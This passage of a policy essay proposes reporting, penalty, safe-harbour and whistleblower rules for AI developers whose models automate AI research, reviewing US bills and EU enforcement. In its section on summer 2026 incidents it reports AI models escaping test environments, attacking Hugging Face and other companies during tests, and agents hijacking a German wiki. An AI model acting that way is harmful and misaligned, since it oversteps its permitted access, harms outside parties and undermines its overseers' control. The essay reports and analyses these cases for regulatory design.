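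In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed mandatory inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 Boeing 737s. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure, but Southwest kept flying the same aircraft for about another week, making 1,451 flights. Two FAA inspectors later described the episode to Congress. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine in 2008 and settled for $7.5 million the following year.

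The missed inspections might have qualified for relief, but the flights Southwest operated after discovering them should not have. The supervisor who accepted the disclosure also regularly dealt with the airline. In an AI scheme, someone other than the resident examiner should confirm that the developer has corrected the problem and decide whether it gets relief.

### Forecasts that turn out wrong

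A developer may also worry that an honest forecast will look like a lie in hindsight. Suppose it tells the regulator in March that research will be running at twice its earlier pace by September, and the actual figure is 3.5 times. If the regulator can fine the developer for the difference, next year it will either submit a forecast that is far too high or not submit one.

American securities law addressed this problem in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, after companies complained that investors sued whenever a forecast proved too optimistic. The Act protects a listed company from private lawsuits over a forward-looking statement in either of two main situations:

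- The company labelled the statement as a forecast and added meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong.
- The investor cannot prove that the company knew the statement was false or misleading.

The protection doesn't cover statements about the present. "AI will lead 40% of our research by June" is a forecast, but "AI leads 26% of our research" is a claim about current facts, even though it rests on much judgement. The Act also excludes forecasts made in an initial public offering, so it doesn't cover any that Anthropic made in its November share sale. The SEC can still bring cases over forecasts that the Act protects from investor lawsuits.

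Since either condition is enough, some courts have read the Act as protecting a company that gave good warnings even if it knew its forecast was false. An AI rule should require both honest belief and specific warnings, and "Progress in AI is uncertain" should not count as a specific warning. In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), a federal appeals court let investors continue their lawsuit because the company's warnings might have left out the risks it considered most important. A useful warning from an AI developer would state, for example, that the forecast assumes people will still choose the experiments, and that an internal model due in May might change that.

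The regulator can protect honest forecasts from fines and still learn from them, because the back-test leads to closer checks when forecasts are repeatedly too low.

### Model terms for AI

A drafter could combine these precedents as follows:

> A developer owes no penalty for a late, mistaken or incomplete filing if (a) it notifies the regulator within five working days after any employee, officer or contractor has reasonable grounds to believe that the filing is late or may be wrong, and before it knows that anyone outside the company is asking about the matter; (b) within 30 days of that notice, it files the correct figure, the records behind both figures, and an explanation of how the error happened and what will prevent another; and (c) it has not made an error with the same cause in the previous two years. It still owes the duties that a correct and timely filing would have brought,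 with interest. A forecast or estimate that proves wrong brings no penalty if the developer believed it, labelled it as a forecast or estimate, and stated its method, range and the main reasons it might be wrong. These terms never cover a statement the developer knew was false, the destruction of records, or the conduct that a filing describes.

The deadline is shorter than EPA's 21 days because that would be nearly a quarter of a reporting period. Five working days is enough for a short notice, though not for an investigation. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recommends a similar sequence for incidents where rapid reporting would get in the way of containing the damage. The company would send a simple notice first, then a thorough report once it had resolved the incident or officials asked for one.

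Requiring the records prevents a correction from becoming another understatement. If a developer changes its reported figure from 49 to 50 but the logs show 52, it should get no relief for the remaining two points. The limit on repeated errors stops a developer from filing a figure five points too low every quarter and correcting it a month later. Without the limit, the developer would pay the duties with interest each time, but the regulator would always get the correct figure a month late.

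Excluding deliberate lies matters most, because a developer might otherwise lie and confess only when it saw an investigation coming. On the slope, reporting 49 instead of 52 saves the developer $30 million and costs it $30 million in penalties on average. If the developer could foresee half of the investigations that would catch it, and avoid the penalty in those cases by paying the $30 million it owed, the average cost of the lie would fall to about $15 million. The regulator would then have to nearly double the $1 billion penalty to deter the lie again.

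But a developer that has lied once also needs a reason to stop. The law could set a fixed penalty for confessed lies, separate from the safe harbour, at three times what the lie saved. Here that is $90 million, so a plan to lie and confess later would lose money. Suppose the developer's true index reaches 60 a year later, and outside testers have raised the chance of detection to three percentage points for each point understated. Reporting 49 again would cost it $330 million on average. Confessing would be cheaper, at $200 million, made up of the $90 million penalty and $110 million of extra duties at 60.

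The last exclusion makes these terms stricter than EPA's, since EPA forgives the violation itself as well as any failure to report it. EPA can do this because most of the violations it hears about are minor, whereas an AI incident report may describe an attack on another company. The exclusion still leaves a developer with a reason to hide an incident if reporting it would reveal the developer's own dangerous conduct. A regulator can weaken that incentive by treating prompt disclosure as grounds for a smaller penalty, without guaranteeing one.

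### What relief would have changed for OpenAI and Anthropic

The summer's escapes from test environments are a hard case for these terms. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. On 30 July, Anthropic said that Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. According to Foo (2026) in Reuters, European Commission officials said on 31 July that both developers had told them privately about the incidents before they became public.

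In October the European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. It had found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews reporting cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

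OpenAI had missed earlier chances to report. One of its teams saw models reaching the open internet from a test environment in late May, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Under the model terms, the five-day deadline would have started when the team learned of the problem in May and ended in early June. Even EPA's 21 days, counted from the June alert, would have ended on 18 July. The Commission hasn't published the date OpenAI first told it.

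The table applies the model terms to the failings that an investigation might consider, assuming that the law required a report.

| Possible failing | Would the terms forgive it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's failure to report the May escape by early June | No, because staff already knew about it |
| Gaps in the documents that either company volunteered | Only if it noticed and filled them before the AI Office asked |
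| An early estimate of the damage that proved too low | Yes, if the company believed it, labelled it and gave a range |
| Weak test environments or poor risk assessment | No, because this is the underlying conduct |
| The attacks on outside companies | No, for the same reason |

The safe harbour would therefore not have prevented the planned investigations, though it might have changed what happened in June. OpenAI could have sent a short notice without incurring a reporting penalty, and the regulator could then have asked, more than a month before Hugging Face announced the attack, why the evaluation was still running. But relief from fines only influences people who recognise that they have something to report, and the staff who let the evaluation continue apparently did not recognise this.

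It is also unclear whether European law required a report. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market, and OpenAI has said that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act's exemption for testing before market release probably puts the breach outside its reporting rules. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the law requires no report, a company faces no penalty for a late one, so a safe harbour would give it no relief. Drafters should therefore extend the duty to internal models before they offer relief from it.

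A separate incident shows why the timing of a notice should be public. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, mostly unnoticed until outside researchers found them. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September, weeks after its leadership learned of it. The Commission later acknowledged an incident report but would not say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The EU's Code of Practice allows five days for reporting cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm, but nobody has shown that this incident involved either. If a regulator doesn't publish the date of a notice, outsiders can't tell whether a company earned its relief.

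Other developers may conclude from the planned investigations that candour is a mistake. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting stays almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will attract more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. This is a real problem, but OpenAI could not have counted on keeping the attack secret, since Hugging Face had already detected it. If the Commission does fine OpenAI, it should state how much larger the fine would have been without the company's disclosures, so that rivals can see the benefit of candour.

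### When a safe harbour becomes immunity

Critics of safe harbours fear that relief for honest mistakes will grow into protection for everything a company does. Under the scheme proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation, no examination result, whether from the government or a private verifier, would give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability. Complying with the federal rules would not protect a developer from liability under state law either.

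The group is right that passing an examination should not be a legal defence. Such a defence would have rewarded Volkswagen for using software that cheated emissions tests. Developers would also push for the most lenient examiner, because a pass would protect them in court. Once a company had passed, it would have less reason to look for problems the examiner had missed.

A safe harbour for corrections works differently, because the company gets relief only by revealing something the regulator didn't know. The group's own scheme also spares good-faith corrections, and the model terms follow that distinction. A developer that finds an error in June gets relief for correcting it, whether or not it passed an examination in March.

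The relief should also bind only the regulator that receives the reports. Hugging Face should remain free to sue OpenAI, and state attorneys general should remain free to investigate. After the breach, 15 US states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent it a subpoena. Developers will object that a candid correction could become the best evidence against them. A reasonable compromise is to keep the notice out of private lawsuits but let claimants obtain the logs and emails that already existed. The notice then can't hurt the company in those lawsuits, and claimants can still get any evidence they would have had without it.

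A regulator could still expand the relief over time by routinely accepting weak explanations from companies it deals with every quarter. To make this visible, it should publish how many requests it granted and refused, how large the errors were, and how many errors evaluators later found to be worse than the company had admitted. The provision should also expire after three years unless the legislature renews it, so that lawmakers have to look at those numbers.

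## Put the parts together and check a draft rule

Most of these designs depend on another, so a legislature that adopts only one may get little from it. Information-only reporting, for example, reduces what a developer gains by lying, but never quite to zero. Suppose a developer expects that a truthful figure would still cost it $5 million in leaked secrets and awkward questions. With a 3% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be about $167 million to deter even that small lie. A promise not to punish truthful reports must therefore be paired with a penalty for false ones, and the regulator must be free to use a filing to prove that the filing itself was false.

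A slope, where the chance of detection rises with the size of the understatement, requires a figure that outsiders can check. In the running example, a $1 billion penalty was enough because each point of understatement raised the chance of detection by one percentage point. If the duties depended on the developer's own estimate of research acceleration, each point might raise it by only a tenth as much, and the penalty would have to be $10 billion.

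A safe harbour works best when an employee might report the error first. A developer that mistakenly reported 49 instead of 52 can admit the error and pay $30 million in duties. If it stays silent, a 3% chance of a $1 billion penalty also costs it $30 million on average, so it has no financial reason to come forward. If 40 employees might tell the regulator and the chance of detection is 35%, silence costs $350 million on average. If the company files its correction hours after an employee's tip, the regulator should still pay the employee, or staff will learn that a quick correction can cancel their award.

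### What to adopt first

Definitions come first, because nobody can compare two filings that count different things. Record-keeping should start on the same day, since a regulator can calculate a figure from old logs but can't recover deleted ones. A statute could phase in the rest on fixed dates:

1. **At once:** definitions, record-keeping and protection for people who speak up.
2. **After three months:** confidential quarterly filing, with limits on how officials may use the filings, penalties for lies and a safe harbour.
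3. **After nine months:** outside measurement, starting with compute and payroll.
4. **After 15 months:** graduated duties, and then any firm stops.

Duties come after outside measurement because evaluators need a few quarters to learn how much careful people disagree about the same company. If their estimates often differ by five points, the slope has to be gentle.

Developers that know duties are coming may file low figures from the start. The duties should therefore depend on the latest checked figure, so that a low early filing doesn't reduce later duties and leaves the developer with an awkward jump to explain. The regulator should also announce evaluators' visits well in advance, because companies correct errors most readily when they expect someone to find those errors.

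The Carnegie Endowment study by Singer and colleagues describes a dilemma in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, and those that wait leave the public exposed. This order partly resolves the dilemma because filing produces evidence before the expensive duties begin. But 15 months is a long time when Anthropic's figure for AI-led work went from about 1% to 26% in six months. The schedule depends on how quickly evaluators can be hired, so a legislature that wants to move faster should fund them before it passes the rest.

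### The FRONTIER Act

Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives contain some of these parts. In July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has three tiers of duties. Each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Public report when it releases a model; incident reports within 72 hours |
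| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published safety framework; yearly outside audit; confidential summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

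The tiers depend on money, so a developer can't move down a tier by reporting a weaker model. The bill also counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident, whether or not it hurts anyone. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July breakout.

For research automation, the bill has much the same gap as the state laws. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's and doesn't mention AI that speeds up AI research. It forbids false statements in the public reports, and material misrepresentations in the report that a very large developer must file after each regular assessment by its verifier. Neither ban covers the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. A general federal criminal law forbids lying to officials, but prosecutors would have to prove that the lie was wilful. The bill's maximum fine is $1 million for each day a violation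 continues. Even if a court applied that fine to a false summary, the developer would have to leave the lie uncorrected for almost three years before the total reached the $1 billion that the running example's slope requires.

The bill's arrangement is close to the opposite of NASA's with pilots. The summaries would go to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and nothing in the bill stops the Secretary from relying on a summary to do so. A provisional order could last 45 days, and courts could hear only constitutional objections until the Secretary issued a final order. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the summaries, and could sue.

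In return, developers would get some protection from orders like the one Anthropic received in June. Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only by using the bill's emergency power. They could still invoke export law by citing a different danger, such as a foreign military's access to the model.

The bill has no whistleblower section, although the earlier draft did, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes. The bill would also displace state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). California's protections for employees might survive, because the subjects listed in the bill concern what developers disclose. Its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk probably would not survive,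 so the bill could weaken existing protection against false summaries. Americans for Responsible Innovation would instead let a federal rule replace a state one only where it covers the same conduct and protects the public at least as well. The group said in July that the bill improved on the earlier draft but needed critical changes.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in June. It would give developers seven days to report several kinds of event to the Secretary of Commerce. Among other events, a developer would have to report evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can materially accelerate or automate AI research, if the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could seriously affect national security or public safety. The bill applies to models that the Secretary designates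 and does not require that they have been released.

The word "unprompted" could exclude most research automation, because staff normally tell their agents what to work on. The duty also depends on what the developer knows or reasonably believes, so a company that avoids measuring has less to report. And the bill requires a description of an event, but no regular figure that would show whether automation later rose from 20% to 40%.

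Its limits on the use of reports are better than the FRONTIER Act's. No federal, state or local government could use a report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, and agencies that receive the information from Commerce would face the same limits. But officials could still use a report to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety, and the Commerce Department could have used those words to defend the June order. The Secretary would also have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about the reports, within 48 hours in the most urgent cases, which won't reassure a developer that fears political attention.

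The maximum penalty is $2 million per violation, and each day counts separately. The Secretary could inspect records and subpoena witnesses, but the bill does not provide for regular outside measurement or whistleblower protection. A drafter could usefully add the bill's limits on use, with a narrower exception, to the FRONTIER Act's quarterly summaries and outside assessments.

Both bills are still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), which lists the FRONTIER Act as pending, and its *Bill Texts* (2026), which lists Moran's bill with one sponsor and no amendments. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that, in August, a co-sponsor wanted the committee to take up the act in September and add language on containing models. On 16 September, Trahan's office announced a bipartisan push for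 House leaders to act immediately on AI. The next day, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Five rules against six designs

The table compares the laws in force or about to start with the FRONTIER Act and the scheme from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

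| Design | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code | FRONTIER Act (bill) | ARI scheme (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduated duties | Two tiers by size | Two tiers by size | Extra duties for the most advanced models | Three tiers by size | One tier; responses begin at thresholds in each framework |
| Freedom from penalties for truth | No promise | No promise | No promise | No promise, but limits on who sees reports | No penalty for truth alone; restrictions can follow |
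| Outside measurement | Optional | Optional | Commission can demand access to models | Auditors and licensed verifiers, hired by the developer | Government examiners first; private verifiers later, paid through a central fund |
| Penalties for lies | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million a day, but no ban on false quarterly summaries | For knowing lies and missing records; no amount set |
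| Whistleblower protection | Any employee for violations; safety staff for dangers | Existing state law, including contractors | EU directive, including contractors | None | For people who disclose violations |
| Safe harbour | Reasonable good-faith statements | Reasonable good-faith statements | None | Reasonable good-faith statements in public reports | Good-faith corrections |

None of the five columns has all six designs in a strong form. The ARI scheme comes closest and is the only one that requires figures on research automation. Its main weakness is that a truthful report can still lead to a costly pause. The FRONTIER Act strengthens its outside assessment by requiring the licensed verifier to send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, and by letting the government order another assessment to reproduce the findings. But the developer still chooses its verifier,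 as Gujarat's plants once did.

### Signs that developers are still under-reporting

A regulator that has adopted all six designs still needs to know whether they work. One warning sign is a reported figure that climbs and then stops just below a threshold. Suppose a developer reports 38, 44, 48, 49 and 49 over five quarters, and a new duty begins at 50. Its automation may have stalled, but if its agents used 20% more computing power in each of the last two quarters, the regulator should ask what they were doing.

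Each time a developer changes how it calculates its reported figure, the regulator should also record how close the developer was to the next threshold. If three of four changes came within five points of a threshold and all three lowered the figure, the developer is unlikely to have made those three to improve measurement.

Hiring provides weaker evidence. If a developer claims that people still run most of its experiments, but it has doubled the number of experiments without adding staff, it needs to explain how. Staff growth doesn't show that a low reported level of automation is accurate, since headcount and automation can rise together.

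Later releases allow a more exact check if the developer must save its internal models. Suppose a developer reported in June that its best model scored 60% on a named test, and in December back-checkers get 74% from the saved June model. Some of that gap may come from better tools. The back-checkers can estimate how much by running the new tools on an older model whose original score nobody disputes. If that model's score rises by four points, better tools probably explain about four of the 14 points, and the developer has to account for the other ten.

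These signs may also point to a developer that reports accurately but has rearranged its work to stay below a threshold, as American companies did with their public float. Such a developer hasn't lied, so the remedy is to change the definition.

### Why statistical tests fail with a handful of firms

Dharmapala could detect bunching among American companies because he had more than a thousand annual reports from just below the threshold. Five AI developers are too few for such a test. If their true figures were equally likely to fall anywhere between 40 and 80, two or more would be in the five points below a given threshold about 12% of the time, even if nobody cheated. A year of quarterly filings gives 20 numbers, but they aren't independent, since a developer at 48 in March will probably be close to that in June. Benford's law doesn't help either, because it suits numbers that range from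 tens to millions, and an index between 40 and 80 can't begin with a 1.

With a small number of developers to oversee, an AI regulator can examine every developer every year and compare each with its own past. A tax office, which receives millions of returns, uses statistics to choose which ones to examine.

### Is quarterly filing fast enough?

If filings are due 30 days after a quarter ends, the regulator may not learn of a 1 January change until 30 April. A figure rising as fast as Anthropic's did in 2026 would gain about 17 points in those four months. According to IFP, the length of software tasks that models can complete doubles roughly every seven months, so it would grow by almost half over the same period.

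Quarterly filing is fast enough for setting duties and for figures that auditors must check, but too slow to serve as an alarm. A weekly calculation of the compute share can serve as one, with a notice sent whenever the share has risen by five points. Using a four-week average would keep one large training run from setting off a false alarm. At Anthropic's pace, the regulator would get a notice about every five weeks. If the pace rose fivefold, notices would come weekly and the four-week average would be badly out of date, so only examiners with live access to the logs could keep up.

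### A specimen rule

The rule below applies the six designs to AI research automation. Its numbers are illustrative. The Office should be part of an agency that has no power to restrict models.

> 1. **Coverage.** This rule applies to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.
> 2. **Quarterly filing.** Within 30 days of each quarter's end, the developer files confidentially with the Office (a) its autonomous share, meaning the percentage of its research chip-hours, including contractors', spent on agent sessions that ran for at least an hour without substantive human direction; (b) its strongest internal model's scores on tests that the Office names; and (c) its own estimates of how much research AI leads and how much this speeds up progress, with methods and ranges.
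> 3. **Rapid notice.** The developer calculates the autonomous share weekly and notifies the Office within four business days if the four-week average is five points above the last filed figure.
> 4. **Records and methods.** The developer keeps the saved models and logs behind each figure for five years. Chip-hours without logs count as autonomous. It announces a new method before it knows the result and reports under both methods for four quarters.
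> 5. **Use.** No government body may use a filing, or information derived from it, to penalise or restrict the developer, except to enforce this rule. The Office may use filings to decide where to send examiners.
> 6. **Duties.** For each point of autonomous share above 20, up to 60, the developer admits outside testers for two days a quarter and spends 0.2% of its research compute on safety work. The figures in 2(b) and 2(c) create no duties.
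> 7. **Measurement.** The Office assigns evaluators, pays them from a levy on developers and has a second team repeat a random fifth of their work.
> 8. **Penalties.** At the attorney general's request, a court may fine a developer up to $1 billion for each knowingly false filing or deliberate destruction of records. For a careless error, the developer pays the cost of the duties it avoided, with interest and an extra charge.
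> 9. **Corrections.** A developer pays no fine or extra charge for an honest error if it notifies the Office within five working days of having reason to suspect it, and before it knows of any outside inquiry, then files the correct figure within 30 days. It still owes the avoided duties, with interest.
> 10. **Speaking up.** Nobody may retaliate against a person who tells the Office about suspected under-reporting, whether or not it is lawful. The Office pays an award if the tip changes a filed figure by at least three points.

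Clause 1 has no revenue test, so it covers a company that uses its models only in-house and sells nothing. Clause 5 has no exception for emergencies, so a legislature that wants one should write a separate power with its own evidence requirement and time limit.

### Two developers, one year

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each spend $1.5 billion a quarter on research compute. Each point above 20 costs each of them $3 million a quarter in safety work. The testers' visits cost little by comparison. Both have the same true autonomous share all year, but only Alder plans to report it.

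| Quarter | True share | Safety work owed | Alder files | Birch files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 18% | None | 18% | 18% |
| April to June | 24% | $12 million | 22%, corrected to 24% | 19% |
| July to September | 31% | $33 million | 31% | 19% |
| October to December | 40% | $60 million | 40% | 40%, after an investigation |

In early June, Alder's weekly figure passes 23%, and Alder sends a rapid notice. The Office sends examiners, who confirm the rise and leave. In August an engineer notices that the second filing left out a contractor's data centre that ran mostly agents. Alder notifies the Office three days later, corrects the figure to 24%, and pays for the missing $6 million of safety work, plus interest. It also tells the Office, at no cost, that by its own estimate AI now leads about 45% of its research. By the end of the year Alder is spending 4% of its research compute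 on safety work.

In April a manager at Birch sets up a script that sends each agent a meaningless message every 50 minutes, so that few sessions appear to last an hour. Birch reports a figure of 19% in July. In September, nine days before the quarter ends, it announces a new method that excludes agents that check code. Clause 4 still requires the old method, so in October Birch reports 17% under the new method and 19% under the old one.

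The evaluators now have two of the warning signs. The share has stayed just below 20% for two quarters, and the method changed as the share reached that level. The job logs show a third sign, which is that the chip-hours used by Birch's agents have risen by more than two-thirds since March. In November a researcher tells the Office about the script. The evaluators draw 200 sessions at random, find messages exactly 50 minutes apart, and recalculate the share at 31%. The researcher gets an award. Birch can't use clause 9, because it knew both filings were false.

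The two lies saved Birch $45 million. If evaluators give the Office a three-percentage-point chance of detection for each point understated, Birch ran a 15% risk of being caught with its second filing and a 36% risk with its third. A fine of $100 million for each lie would have made both unprofitable on average. That is a tenth of the penalty needed on the running example's slope, because each point costs Birch less and is harder to hide. The $1 billion maximum allows larger fines for a developer that has far more to gain from lying.

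Birch had better ways to cheat. It could have run its agents on chips rented by a separate company, and the evaluators would have needed the chip supplier's records or a witness to find them. It could also have let a model choose its experiments in short conversations with managers. That would have used almost no compute and broken no clause, and the Office would have learned of it only from Birch's own estimates or from someone present.
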